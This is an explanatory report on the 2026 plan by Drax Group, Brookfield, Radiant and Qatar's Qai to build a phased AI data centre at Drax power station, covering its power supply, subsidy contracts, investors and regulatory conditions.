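# The Brookfield and Qai data centre at Drax power station

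## What did Drax, Brookfield and Qai agree in November 2026?

Drax power station, in North Yorkshire, England, makes electricity mainly by burning wood pellets. On 3 November 2026 its owner, Drax Group, announced a plan for an AI data centre on the same estate. Drax's partners are the investment company Brookfield and Radiant, Brookfield's AI infrastructure business. A joint venture between Brookfield and Qai, a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, would fund the project. Brookfield estimates that the first phase, due to open in early 2028, would cost £2.5bn and that the whole project could cost more than £20bn.

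The companies signed an agreement to develop a partnership, and all of these plans are conditional. On the day of the announcement, the project had no tenant or planning permission, and the companies had not made a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money to build.

### Megawatts, and the power station

A data centre is a building, or group of buildings, full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. An AI data centre has chips suited to the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Drax's page about the project, *Enabling the UK's digital future*, lists chatbot requests, banking fraud checks and support for healthcare decisions as examples of this work.

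Developers give the size of data centres in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, because the electricity a site can draw sets a firm limit on how many chips it can run at once. Floor area and chip counts are less useful measures, since two halls of the same area can hold very different amounts of computing and chips change with every generation. Power is also what developers in Britain struggle to get. BCLP's *the energy nexus uk data centres and power strategy*, a law firm's paper for developers and investors, opens by stating that power decides which UK projects get built, and it puts the demand of AI campuses in the hundreds of megawatts.

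On the project page, Drax gives its megawatt figures simply as "capacity", which could mean the power for the computers alone or for the whole site, including cooling. Cooling typically needs a good deal of electricity, so if the first 100 MW covers only the computers, the site would draw somewhat more than 100 MW from the grid.

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) uses 100 megawatt-hours in an hour and, because it runs day and night, about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. A 1 gigawatt (GW) site uses 8.76 TWh a year. Drax's generators can produce 2.6 GW, which would come to nearly 23 TWh a year if they ran at full power throughout. But under the subsidy contract that runs from April 2027 to March 2031, which Drax announced in *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025), they are to produce only about 6 TWh a year,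 an average of just under 700 MW.

The contract covers four generating units, which all burn biomass (plant material used as fuel). The station used to burn coal. Most of the fuel is now wood pellets, with some straw and sunflower pellets, according to Hunt (2026), *Drax unveils £20bn plans for new data centre*, a City AM newspaper report. Drax calls the 2.6 GW "dispatchable", meaning the operators can raise or lower output when the grid needs it, which they could not do with a wind farm.

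Stan (2026), in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, gives the estate as more than 1,000 acres and its grid access as about 4 GW, figures that appear in almost every account of the project. Grid access is the capacity of the site's connection to the national transmission network. It exceeds the station's working generating capacity by about 1.4 GW, but this does not necessarily mean that a data centre could draw the difference from the grid. The right to draw power from the grid is separate from the right to send power to it, and a power station mostly needs the right to send.

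### The three phases

Drax was considering a data centre before it formed the partnership. In its December 2025 *Trading Update*, it told investors that it was preparing a planning application for a "potential option" of about 100 MW, with an ambition to expand to more than 1 GW after 2031. The update's highlights list no stage between the two. In a 2026 update, Drax said it was still preparing the application and hoped to submit it in the coming months.

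In November 2026 the company added the partners, the estimates of cost and a middle phase. It published the news as a statement to the stock exchange, Drax's *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre*, with a press release alongside. The plan now has this shape:

| Phase | Size | Date | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Up to 100 MW | Operating from the first quarter of 2028 | The public grid |
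| Phase 2 | About 500 MW | 2028 to 2031 | Drax's own generators, directly |
| Phase 3 | No separate figure; the total would pass 1 GW | After 2031 | Drax's own generators, directly |

Phase 1 would be "front of the meter", meaning the data centre would buy electricity through the public grid rather than take it directly from the power station next door. The later phases would be "behind the meter", with Drax's generators supplying the data centre directly on the same site under a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generator. Only the supply arrangements for these later phases fit City AM's headline, which describes the data centre as "powered by burning wood".

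Sources disagree about the size of Phase 2. On its project page, Drax states an ambition "to ramp up to 500MW of capacity between 2028 and 2031", which most readers would take as the site's total by 2031, including the first 100 MW. *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station* (Sean, 2026), a piece for the newsletter Second Order, gives the same sequence of up to 100 MW, then up to 500 MW, then more than 1 GW. But Hunt, who filed on the morning of the announcement, writes that the second phase adds "an extra 500 megawatts", and Stan writes "another 500MW". Investegate, a website that republishes company announcements, also describes Phase 2 as "an additional 500MW" in a machine-generated summary above the stock-exchange statement.

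The second reading is probably right. Hunt and Stan were both reporting the announcement, and it is hard to see why both would have turned a total into an addition. This reading also fits the subsidy contract, under which Drax may ask to send up to 500 MW from its own generators to a data centre. Phase 1 would take nothing directly from those generators, so a Phase 2 that used the whole allowance would bring the site's total to about 600 MW. Drax's phrase could also mean a rise *of* up to 500 MW, though that is not the natural reading. This evidence is not conclusive. If the project page is literally correct, the site would have 500 MW in 2031, and Phase 3 would have to supply more than 500 MW, instead of more than 400 MW, to reach the advertised gigawatt.

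Drax also uses different wording for different phases. It is "targeting" Phase 1, and gives its size and opening quarter. It describes Phases 2 and 3 as an "ambition", and gives neither a size nor an end date for Phase 3. The headline figures of more than 1 GW and more than £20bn therefore depend mostly on Phases 2 and 3, about which Drax has promised less.

### Who does what

Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection* (2026), which closely follows the stock-exchange statement, gives the clearest breakdown of the roles. Drax supplies the land, the planning work and what the companies call power integration, which means fitting the data centre's supply together with the station and the grid. In Phase 1, this includes managing the power the site imports.

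Radiant designs the data centre and finds its customers. Before construction starts, it is to sign up anchor customers, the main customers whose commitment makes a data centre worth building. The joint venture of Brookfield and Qai, formed in 2025, supplies the capital and some of the operating expertise.

It is less clear who would run the data centre from day to day. Drax writes that it, Brookfield and Radiant will "jointly develop, deliver and operate" it, without specifying how they would divide the work. Sean assumes that Radiant, as a computing business, could build and run the data halls itself.

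The headline of Drax's press release, which appears in Biomass Magazine as *Drax, Brookfield, Radiant and Qai announce £20 billion partnership*, names all four companies, but the opening line lists only Drax, Brookfield and Radiant as partners. Drax's project page names the same three and does not mention Qai. Qai contributes money through the joint venture, which is "to provide capital" according to the standfirst of MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026). "Drax, Brookfield and Qai agreed" is therefore fair shorthand for who backs the project, but it is not safe to infer from it that Qai signed a contract with Drax.

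Brookfield owns the business that must find the tenant, and it is also a partner in the venture that would provide the money once there is a tenant.

### What the companies have committed to

Drax has described the agreement in at least three ways. It uses "strategic partnership" in the title of its stock-exchange statement and "£20 billion partnership to deliver" the data centre in the heading of its press release. The most exact wording is on the project page, where Drax writes that it "had signed an agreement to develop a strategic partnership" with Brookfield and Radiant. Read strictly, this means the companies have agreed to work out a partnership, which would then develop, build and operate the data centre.

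Drax lists the conditions for Phase 1 in the same place. The phase needs planning approvals, as well as regulatory and network approvals from the government and "the relevant agencies", since a site needs permission to draw 100 MW from the grid. It also needs "an acceptable tenant", which suggests that the partners could turn down a customer, for instance one whose finances looked too weak to support a long lease. The companies must still negotiate the "necessary commercial agreements", so the signed agreement evidently does not settle all the terms. Drax does not list these agreements, but on a project of this kind they would normally cover the land, the power and the tenant's lease.

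The last condition is that each party takes a final investment decision. Even if every other condition were met, including planning approval, the grid operator's approval of the supply and a signed tenant, Brookfield or Drax could still decide that the return was too low. On its project page, Drax sets no date for these decisions and mentions no penalty for a company that withdraws.

The £2.5bn is Brookfield's estimate of the investment in Phase 1, including chips, and the money is not yet committed. It is therefore too strong to say that Brookfield and Qai have "agreed to invest £2.5bn". Stan links to a Bloomberg report whose web address contains the words "Brookfield Qai to invest 2.5 billion", and a reader who saw only that would reasonably think the money was committed. Stan describes the investment conditionally, saying that the sum "would go into the first phase" and that the money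 "would come through" the joint venture. Nexithon Technologies accurately calls the announcement "a partnership to develop, not a commitment to build", but the same article describes Drax as already "renting out" its grid connection, although nobody has yet signed to rent it.

The agreement moved the project forward. A year earlier, Drax had an option, a planning application in preparation and no named backer. It now has a prospective funder, a business responsible for finding a tenant, and an opening date against which outsiders can check progress. Signing this kind of agreement before finding a tenant is normal, because data centre investors usually want a customer's commitment before they make their own. As of November 2026, Brookfield and Qai intend to fund a first phase costing about £2.5bn if it gets its approvals, tenant and contracts, and if they still want to build it then.

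Drax would also need consent for the later phases, because they would divert subsidised generating capacity to a private customer. The decision lies with the government and the Low Carbon Contracts Company (LCCC), the government-owned company that is the other party to the subsidy contract. They would consider value for money for consumers, energy security and sustainability, and could refuse. Phase 1 does not need this consent because its electricity would come from the public grid, so the first 100 MW could go ahead even if the later phases never did.

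## Why does Drax want a data centre at its power station?

Drax's next subsidy contract for the power station ends in March 2031, and the company has not announced anything to replace it. A long contract to sell the station's electricity to a data centre could replace the subsidy. A data centre would also let Drax earn money from land, cooling equipment and a grid connection left over from the coal era. Replacing the subsidy is probably the more important reason, but it applies only to the later phases, since Phase 1 would buy its power through the public grid.

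### From coal to subsidised wood

Drax's roots in coal power go back to 1967, and it listed on the stock market in 2005, according to *DRAX GROUP plant KI-Rechenzentrum am Pelletkraftwerk* (2026), a German financial news article. The station had six coal units with a combined output of almost 4 GW, so its grid access is much larger than its present generating capacity. Between 2013 and 2018 Drax converted four of the units to biomass, and in 2023 it closed the other two. In *Drax's Biggest Deal Marks its Next Transformation*, Drax's chief executive, Will Gardiner, says this turned Western Europe's largest coal-fired station into Britain's largest single source of renewable electricity.

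The converted units qualified for subsidy because the government counts biomass as a renewable fuel. Three of them receive it through the Renewables Obligation, which requires electricity suppliers to hold certificates for a share of the power they sell. Drax earns certificates by generating power and sells them in addition to the electricity, and suppliers recover the cost through customers' bills. The fourth unit has a Contract for Difference (CfD) instead. Both arrangements end in March 2027.

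### The contract for 2027 to 2031

On 5 November 2025 Drax announced that it had signed a new CfD with the government-owned LCCC, covering all four units from April 2027 to March 2031. In a CfD the two sides agree a price per megawatt-hour, called the strike price. When a reference market price is below the strike price, the LCCC pays the generator the difference with money from electricity bills, and when it is above, the generator pays the LCCC the difference.

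The strike price is £109.90/MWh in 2012 money, but CfD prices rise with inflation, so Drax will receive much more. The existing one-unit contract started from £100 in 2012 money, and Drax gives that contract's price for the year to March 2027 as about £147. The same adjustment turns £109.90 into about £162, and one more year of inflation will raise it further before the new contract starts.

If the reference price for a winter were £80/MWh, the LCCC would pay Drax £82 for each megawatt-hour it generated under the contract. If Drax had sold the power for £80, it would receive £162 in total. If the reference price were £180, Drax would have to pay back £18.

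The reference price is a "season-ahead" price, which reflects what buyers pay before a season begins for a steady supply throughout it. The top-up therefore stays the same whatever Drax gets for its power on the day. On a cold, still evening when power sells for £120, Drax would receive £202 including the top-up. On a windy night when power sells for £30, it would receive £112, which might not justify burning the pellets. The contract supports only about 6 TWh a year, so Drax has good reason to save that output for the expensive hours.

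Drax may sell electricity above 6 TWh, but only at the market price. This is worth doing when prices are unusually high. Between late February and late April 2026, Drax added a net 0.2 TWh to its contracted sales at an average of about £201/MWh, and between the end of July and mid-September it added 0.3 TWh at about £176/MWh. The average for all its contracted 2026 sales outside the existing CfD was about £85/MWh, so Drax can profit from selling in the highest-priced hours, though there may not be many of them.

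### How the new support compares with today's

The government said the terms it announced in February 2025 would halve Drax's subsidy. Drax's published figures imply a similar cut. In September 2026 Drax valued the certificates attached to its contracted sales at more than £800m. Nearly all of these certificates are for the fifteen months from January 2026 to March 2027, so they are worth at least £640m a year. The unit with its own CfD has contracted sales of about 3.8 TWh a year. At a reference price of £80 per MWh, its top-up would add about £250m a year.

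| | Until March 2027 | April 2027 to March 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of support | Certificates for three units, a CfD for one | A CfD for all four |
| Subsidised output per year | About 15 TWh | About 6 TWh |
| Estimated support per year | About £900m | About £490m |
| Estimated support per MWh | About £60 | About £82 |

These are rough estimates in current money. The output in the first column includes some hydroelectric power, and a different reference price would change both totals. Even so, total support falls by nearly half because Drax will generate much less subsidised electricity, although support per megawatt-hour rises.

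Whether the contract is a good deal for consumers depends on what it is compared with. In Drax's statement on the contract, Gardiner cites an estimate by the consultancy Baringa that the contract will save up to £3.1bn over four years. The estimate compares Drax with other generators that can produce power on demand, so it does not mean that bills will fall by £3.1bn. According to Argus Media, an energy news service, the government offered the subsidy mainly for security of supply and because biomass was cheaper than gas.

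### What ends in March 2031

Drax reports its profit mainly as adjusted EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, excluding exceptional items. Argus Media reports that the company was aiming for an average of £100m to £200m a year from the station under the new contract. The top-up in the example above, about £490m a year, is between two and five times as large. Without the top-up or much higher power prices, the station could not keep producing the same output at a profit.

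In September 2026, Biomass Magazine's *Drax provides update on biomass contracting for Drax Power Station* reported that Drax had substantively contracted all the outside fuel the station needs for the CfD period. Together with the CfD, these contracts settle most of the company's fuel supply and much of its income up to March 2031.

Some analysts have assumed that the station will close at that point. *J.P. Morgan resumes Drax coverage with 1,000p target, sees 46% upside*, an article on the bank's 2025 valuation, says the bank modelled the station as running until 2031 and having no value afterwards. Analysts at Citi were slightly more hopeful after Drax signed the CfD. They still doubted that biomass is economically viable, clean or sustainable, but Digital Look's *Drax powers ahead after Citi upgrade to buy* quotes their view that the contract had "dampened its cashflow cliff" and given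 the company time to look for other opportunities.

A large data centre is one such opportunity. At 1 GW it would use nearly one and a half times as much electricity as the new CfD supports, and it would need that power day and night. Steady output would let Drax spread the station's fixed costs over more electricity, so the customer might pay less than the full £162/MWh, though probably still well above £80 because the pellets are expensive. If a technology company thought the supply was worth that price, it would in effect take over a cost that bill payers now bear.

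Drax might also get another subsidy. The government has already extended support beyond 2027 because it wanted reliable generation, and a later government could do the same in 2030. A data centre would make Drax less dependent on that decision.

### The data centre plan before the partnership

Drax has described the project in several ways since late 2025:

| Drax's statement | First phase | Longer-term plan |
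|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 100 MW, as soon as 2027 | Over 1 GW after 2031 |
| February 2026 | 100 MW from 2027 | 1.2 GW |
| April 2026 | About 100 MW, no date | Over 1 GW after 2031 |
| September 2026 | About 100 MW, no date | "Large-scale", no figure |
| November 2026 | Up to 100 MW in early 2028 | About 500 MW in 2028 to 2031, then over 1 GW in total |

In its December 2025 trading update, the most detailed of the early statements, Drax said it had identified land at the power station for the first phase and would import electricity through transformers that had once served the coal units. It also listed what it thought a data centre developer would want from the site, including cooling, security and skilled staff. Drax did not promise to build, because any decision would need a full assessment of the cost and the investment case, and it would have to set up a commercial structure,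 possibly with joint ventures.

In its annual results, Drax (2026) then presented a data centre of about 1.2 GW as one of its opportunities to invest in "energy transition and AI growth". Gardiner linked this to the CfD subsidy contract, which he called "an inflection point for the Group" (Northern Financial Review, *Drax plans to return £1bn to shareholders in 2026*, 2026). He argued that the contract gave the company a foundation and that the growth of AI offered it a way to expand.

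By the end of April, the company's trading update had only one sentence about the data centre. When Drax published its half-year results on 30 July, it expected to submit a planning application in the second half of the year, according to Chourasia's Reuters report, *UK's Drax first-half profit slides, still expects to meet full-year estimates*. Adjusted profit for the half-year had fallen 39% to £279m. In September the company was still preparing the application.

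### The Capital Markets Day

Investors could ask about the project soon after the announcement. Drax's *Notice of Capital Markets Day* scheduled a presentation to investors and analysts for 23 November 2026, with a trading update the same day. Drax said in September that the event would give more detail on its plans for growth through the decade.

Rahman (2026), in *Drax broadens energy generation portfolio as demand expected to soar*, reports that Drax's trading update expected 2026 profit to be significantly above analysts' average forecast of £721m. Drax also aimed for a profit of £800m to £900m in 2029, up from its July target of £650m to £800m, and more than £1bn in 2031. Rahman does not mention the data centre, so gives no figure for its returns or for what Drax would spend on it.

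Drax based its new 2029 target on its existing portfolio and "committed investments". The data centre has no final investment decision, so it presumably does not count as one. The 2031 figure seems to have the same basis. If it does, Drax expects to earn over £1bn that year with no income from a data centre and very little from the subsidy, since the CfD covers only the first three months.

Drax has been buying other sources of profit, which would mean that the company needs the data centre much less than the power station does. Sharecast News' *JPMorgan resumes coverage on Drax with 'overweight' rating* (2026) gives JPMorgan's estimate that the station and the pellet business produced around 80% of group EBITDA in 2022 to 2025 and will produce around 40% in 2026 to 2031.

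### Other uses for the money and the site

In December 2025 Drax set a target of about £3bn of free cash flow between 2025 and 2031. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs, maintenance, interest and tax. About £0.5bn of this is a one-off gain from money tied up in the Renewables Obligation, which returns to Drax when the scheme ends. Drax plans to give more than £1bn to shareholders, which leaves up to about £2bn for new investment. Brookfield estimates that Phase 1 alone will cost £2.5bn, including chips, so Drax could not pay for the data centre by itself without abandoning the rest of its plans.

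Drax has already committed much of the £2bn, or sums of similar size. About £500m is for some 710 MW of battery storage. Drax gets this partly by buying three projects and partly by paying fixed annual fees to control batteries that other companies build and maintain. The first batteries should start operating at the end of 2027. Batteries earn money by storing electricity when it is cheap and releasing it when it is expensive, and they can be built almost anywhere with a suitable grid connection.

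The biggest purchase was Bluefield Solar Income Fund, which owns about 0.9 GW of solar and wind capacity. Drax completed the deal on 31 July 2026 for £561m, or about £1.08bn including Bluefield's debts. Gardiner calls it the largest acquisition in the company's history. Together with the battery and gas projects under development, it will bring the capacity of Drax's other plants to more than 3 GW, exceeding the power station's 2.6 GW for the first time. Drax borrowed to pay for the deal and expects its debt to stay above its long-term target until the end of 2027.

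Drax has said it expects the first battery projects and Bluefield to return significantly more than its cost of capital, and it has bought them outright or signed contracts for them. The data centre is a less certain investment, but it would need less of Drax's own money because Brookfield and Qai would supply the capital. It is also one of the few options that would use the power station itself.

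Drax had hoped to capture the carbon dioxide from burning wood and store it underground, which could have earned it a new kind of subsidy. But the company took a write-down in its 2025 accounts because it considered the technology unlikely to progress in the medium term, according to AJ Bell's *Impairments hit Drax's profit despite record energy generation year* (2026). Drax still mentions carbon capture as a long-term possibility, and a data centre might keep the station open long enough for it to happen.

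Closing the station in 2031 would be the simplest choice, but it would put jobs at risk. Hunt quotes Gardiner saying that the data centre would "protect hundreds of jobs" and help secure the site's long-term future. The site would still have value after closure. The German energy company RWE made a gain of €225m when it sold a UK data centre project, according to *Drax Shares Surge on Data Center Hopes*, and the sale led investors to reconsider what former power station sites might be worth. Drax could in principle stop burning wood and sell or lease its land to a developer. That would bring in money from the land and the grid connection, but not from the generators.

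Drax could also profit from the AI boom without hosting a data centre. Chourasia says the company is betting on growth in batteries and flexible generation as data centres raise demand for power. Those assets would benefit from data centres built anywhere in Britain.

### How investors valued the announcement

Drax's shares rose 8.5% to 877p on the morning of 3 November 2026, which Hunt reports was the largest rise in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized London-listed companies. Drax had roughly 336 million shares in the spring, so the rise of about 69p a share added something like £230m to the company's value. That is a substantial sum for an agreement to develop a partnership, but small compared with the project's cost, which could exceed £20bn.

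The new price was not especially high either. The shares had stood at 882.80p on 30 April, according to *Drax backs outlook, continues to mull options for power station site* (Cutler, 2026). They fell over the summer, and the November announcement took them back to about that level. They had gained a little more a month later, when Drax's chief commercial officer sold some shares at 893.41p on 2 December, according to the company's *Director/PDMR Shareholding*. By then investors had also seen the higher profit forecasts, so it is hard to say how much of the price comes from the data centre.

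Investors had bought the shares on the same hope before. After RWE announced its gain, Drax's shares rose as much as 8.5% to their highest level in more than three years, and analysts at Barclays said the market was "overlooking the upside potential in Drax". Citi's analysts pointed out that investors had historically valued old assets like Drax's at zero. The analysts included some of these assets in their own valuation and thought the company might add about 270p a share in a very favourable case. The rise on 3 November was about a quarter of that amount.

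JPMorgan's recommendation of Drax shares did not depend on a data centre. Its 2025 valuation was 988p a share, even assuming the power station would be worth nothing after 2031, and in August 2026 it set a target price of 960p. A signed contract to supply a data centre into the 2030s would be a good reason to change the assumption about 2031, and any value it added would be on top of JPMorgan's valuation.

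Investors could reasonably decide not to pay much for the project yet, because the agreement gives Drax an option but no agreed income. In Phase 1, Drax would earn money from the land and from services such as managing the power supply, not from its generators. The phase could therefore open on time and make a profit without extending the life of the power station. To extend it, Drax needs the later phases and a customer willing to pay for wood-fired electricity after March 2031.

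Keeping the data centre option open probably costs Drax little. At this stage it is mainly contributing land it already owns and planning work it began before the partners arrived. If the talks with Brookfield fail, Drax will still have the site and can look for another developer, although it would have less time before the subsidy runs out.

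## Who are Brookfield, Radiant and Qai, and what does each bring?

Brookfield would bring experience of building data centres and power plants, and money from large investors. Radiant, a young company that Brookfield created, would bring software and staff for running AI chips and renting them out. Qai would bring money from the Qatari state. Brookfield and Qai have not said how they would split the £2.5bn for Phase 1.

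### Brookfield and its AI programme

Two listed companies share the Brookfield name. The parent, Brookfield Corporation, is based in Toronto (AP, 2025). It owns a majority of Brookfield Asset Management, according to *Brookfield’s profits soar nearly 500% under Carney gov* (Dhaliwal, 2026), an article on the Canadian site Juno News. The asset manager, which is based in New York, runs the AI programme. It manages about $1tn and raised another $25bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Brookfield Asset Management Raises $25B in Q3* (Echikson, 2026).

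Most of that money belongs to clients such as pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which pay Brookfield to invest it. The $1tn is therefore good evidence of Brookfield's ability to raise money, but much weaker evidence of what it could spend on a project in Yorkshire.

In November 2025, Brookfield (2025) announced its AI programme, which would acquire up to $100bn of AI infrastructure, including land, power supplies, data centres and chips. The programme centres on a fund with a target of $10bn. Brookfield hopes to raise the rest by borrowing and from co-investors, who put money directly into particular projects alongside the fund.

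The fund started with $5bn of commitments from a group that included Brookfield, the chip designer Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund. It held its "first close", when a fund formally admits its first investors, in the second quarter of 2026. Total commitments were still $5bn, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Fundraised a Record $77 Billion in the Second Quarter* (2026). Those figures are probably rounded, but they suggest the fund had attracted little new money in seven months.

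Brookfield's list of planned projects grew much faster:

| Project | Main partner | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad | Qai | $20bn |
| AI infrastructure in France | French government | €30bn, up from €20bn |
| On-site power for data centres | Bloom Energy | $25bn, up from $5bn |
| Paducah campus, Kentucky | US Department of Energy | About $100bn |
| Drax | Drax Group | More than £20bn |

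Paducah alone would use up the original $100bn. Brookfield can also draw on its property, credit, energy and general infrastructure funds, and its chief executive, Connor Teskey, told analysts in August that the AI deals "are not all going in the AI fund". Even so, the sums in the table add up to far more than Brookfield has raised for the purpose. Most are best read as the cost of everything the partners would like to build, including parts that others would pay for.

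The Kentucky project, at Paducah, is the closest parallel to Drax. The site is a former uranium enrichment plant that once drew about 3 GW and still has transmission lines, water and fibre connections. The US government asked for offers in November 2025 and chose Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus there (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The energy company NextEra would build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, and Kentucky's state regulators must still approve the power agreement.

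Both projects reuse an industrial site with a strong grid connection. At Paducah, the partners plan to build more generating and storage capacity than the campus needs, so the data centre should not reduce the supply to anyone else. The later phases at Drax, however, would take electricity from generators that already serve the public grid. Paducah is also at too early a stage to show whether Brookfield can finish a project of this kind on time.

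Brookfield has a record in the separate parts of the business. In Brookfield Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026), Sikander Rashid, its head of AI infrastructure, puts its digital infrastructure at about $85bn, including six data centre businesses on five continents. He accepted that it was reasonable to ask whether the industry is building too much, but said Brookfield does not need to forecast demand for AI correctly because it does "not commit capital speculatively". It looks for long contracts that return its investment, plus a profit, before they expire, so it does not have to rely on a renewal or a sale.

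If Brookfield keeps to this policy, the tenant condition at Drax will hold back the £2.5bn until a customer with good credit has signed a contract for several years.

### Radiant

Brookfield launched Radiant alongside the AI fund in November 2025. Radiant began full operations in February 2026, when it merged with Ori Industries, a London company founded in 2019 that made software for running AI chips and rented out chips. A document seen by the news agency valued the combined company at $1.3bn, according to Reuters' *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger* (2026). Brookfield had put in new money, and Reuters could not establish how much of the value came from Ori.

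Much of Radiant's experience comes from Ori. Ori's founder, Mahdi Yahya, became Radiant's president, and Ori's senior team became the merged firm's senior team, according to BusinessCloud. Vishal Padiyar is executive chair. Because of the merger, Drax's description of Radiant as "UK-headquartered" is fair for the business as well as its address.

Radiant sells computing. A conventional data centre developer builds and lets a building with power and cooling, and the tenant installs the computers. A cloud company also owns the computers and charges customers to use them. Kruppa reports in *Brookfield to Start Cloud Business to Lower Cost of AI* that Brookfield was the first major investment firm to attempt the cloud business with AI chips, and that it hopes to compete with Amazon and other large cloud companies on cost.

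The main risk in renting out chips is that they become outdated before the rent has covered their price. To reduce this risk, Radiant signs customers up for a chip's whole useful life, which it estimates at about five years, according to Private Equity Wire's *Brookfield acquires Ori to launch AI chip leasing venture*. If a better chip comes out in year three, the customer still owes two more years of rent.

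At Drax, Radiant could let the first phase to one company that brings its own equipment, or it could fill the halls with chips itself and sell the computing. Brookfield's estimate of £2.5bn includes chips, which suggests the second. In that case the "tenant" might be a customer with a long contract for computing rather than a lease on a building.

Radiant has done nothing of this size before. At the end of 2024, Ori had £42.5m of assets after subtracting its short-term debts. Yahya says in NEFA's *Data Sales Co. Portfolio Client Ori Industries Merges with Radiant* that one finance company provided about $100m over two years to lease chip servers and networking equipment. Phase 1 would cost more than thirty times as much. However, Ori may have had other equipment, and Radiant can now draw on Brookfield's staff and money.

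Radiant's customer list is harder to judge because the companies involved tend to describe customers by type. PwC (2026), which advised Ori on the merger, mentions large cloud companies, governments and businesses in regulated industries. Tech.eu's *Radiant and Ori merge to deliver sovereign AI cloud at utility scale* (2026) adds telecoms firms. Brookfield has also agreed to expand AI computing in South Korea with Nvidia and the Korean internet company Naver, using a "compute platform" in which Nvidia is an investor. Teskey did not name the platform on the August call, but it is probably Radiant.

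Nvidia has agreed to supply Radiant with chips, which may be as useful to the Drax project as anything else Radiant has, because Nvidia's most advanced chips are scarce. But Nvidia also has other financial partners. In August 2026 Brookfield, Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR joined Nvidia in plans to raise more than $500bn for AI computing.

### Qai and the Qatar Investment Authority

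Qai is Qatar's national AI company, and its chairman is Abdulla Al-Misnad. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) launched it in December 2025, the same month that Qai and Brookfield announced their joint venture. Qai was less than a year old when Drax published its plans.

Qai's job is to develop, operate and invest in AI systems and infrastructure in Qatar, the wider Middle East and North Africa, and other countries, according to the Qatar Investment Authority's *Brookfield and Qai Form $20 Billion Strategic Investment Partnership for AI Infrastructure* (2025). Qai is meant to support Qatar National Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil and gas.

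The QIA is a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. Qatar founded it in 2005 to invest the country's reserves, which come largely from selling natural gas. The QIA has to earn a return for future generations of Qataris, but Qai also has a national purpose. A project with an unremarkable profit could therefore still appeal to Qai if the company learned how to build large data centres from it. At Drax, Qai would mainly contribute money, because it is too new to have much operating experience.

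### The $20bn joint venture

On 9 December 2025, Brookfield and Qai announced a $20bn joint venture, mainly to build AI infrastructure in Qatar (Brookfield, 2025). The plans included a large computing centre to serve the region. They also said they would "explore opportunities" to build in "select international markets", and Drax falls into that category. Brookfield was to invest its share through its AI fund.

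The full Drax project would cost £20bn, or $26.8bn at the exchange rate Stan uses. That is more than the $20bn the joint venture was set up to invest in total, including in Qatar. The joint venture could pay for Phase 1 as it stands, since that would take about $3.4bn, roughly a sixth of its $20bn. For the later phases it would have to grow or borrow heavily, unless the tenants bought their own chips.

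When they announced the joint venture, neither partner disclosed the size of its stake, who has control, or whether the $20bn includes borrowing. It is therefore impossible to work out how much Qatari money would go into Phase 1. If lenders supplied 60% of the £2.5bn and the partners split the rest equally, Qai would pay £500m. If there were no borrowing and Qai supplied four-fifths of the money, it would pay £2bn.

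A partner in a joint venture can have more or less control than its stake suggests. In many ventures, a partner with a small stake can veto the largest decisions, such as selling the site or taking on more debt. Brookfield might well manage the investment day to day whatever its share, since it has the staff to do so.

### From Doha and Toronto to Yorkshire

The Qatari state owns the QIA, which controls Qai. Qai is a partner in the joint venture that would finance the data centre.

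The chain of ownership and funding is longer on the Brookfield side. Brookfield Corporation in Toronto owns most of Brookfield Asset Management in New York, which manages the AI fund. The fund's investors supply the money for Brookfield's part of the joint venture, and the fund also backs Radiant. Drax is not part of either side's chain.

The capital is only roughly "Canadian and Qatari". Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority have invested in the AI fund, so each could gain a small indirect interest in the data centre. Ori's backers included the venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and Reuters reports that all of Ori's investors exchanged their holdings for stakes in Radiant.

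Whether Brookfield Asset Management should be called Canadian is debatable. It wants to join the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On the August call, its chief financial officer, Hadley Peer Marshall, said that recent changes reinforced its "position as a U.S. company" and that more than 60% of its employees would be in the United States.

### Qatar's other investments

Qatar has invested in Britain for years, mostly in property and well-known companies. Qatar Holding, the QIA's direct investment arm, bought the Harrods department store in 2010 for a reported £1.5bn. In 2015 the QIA and Brookfield took over the owner of Canary Wharf, the London financial district, for £2.6bn. That deal is probably the best British evidence of how the two work together. It cost about the same as Phase 1 would, but they were buying finished office buildings that already had tenants.

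In May 2022 Qatar promised to invest up to £10bn in Britain over five years, in areas including technology and clean energy. Money for Drax might be part of that sum or additional to it. Governments and companies often announce the same money more than once, so anyone adding up new investment could count it twice.

The QIA has also invested in AI elsewhere. In September 2025 it joined a $13bn funding round for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and formed a data centre partnership of more than $3bn with the investment firm Blue Owl. Other Gulf states are also investing in AI. Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture* notes that Qatar was the second Gulf state in two months to partner with Brookfield on AI, after Kuwait.

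### How UK law treats a foreign state's stake

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 came fully into force in January 2022, so ministers did not review the Harrods or Canary Wharf deals under it. The act lets ministers examine a deal and, if they find a risk to national security, attach conditions, block it, or undo it after it has gone through. The rules apply to buyers from any country, including Britain.

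A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain kinds of work in a sensitive sector. A deal that needs approval but goes ahead without it has no legal effect. Energy and data infrastructure are both on the list of sectors, but that does not by itself mean the duty applies to Drax.

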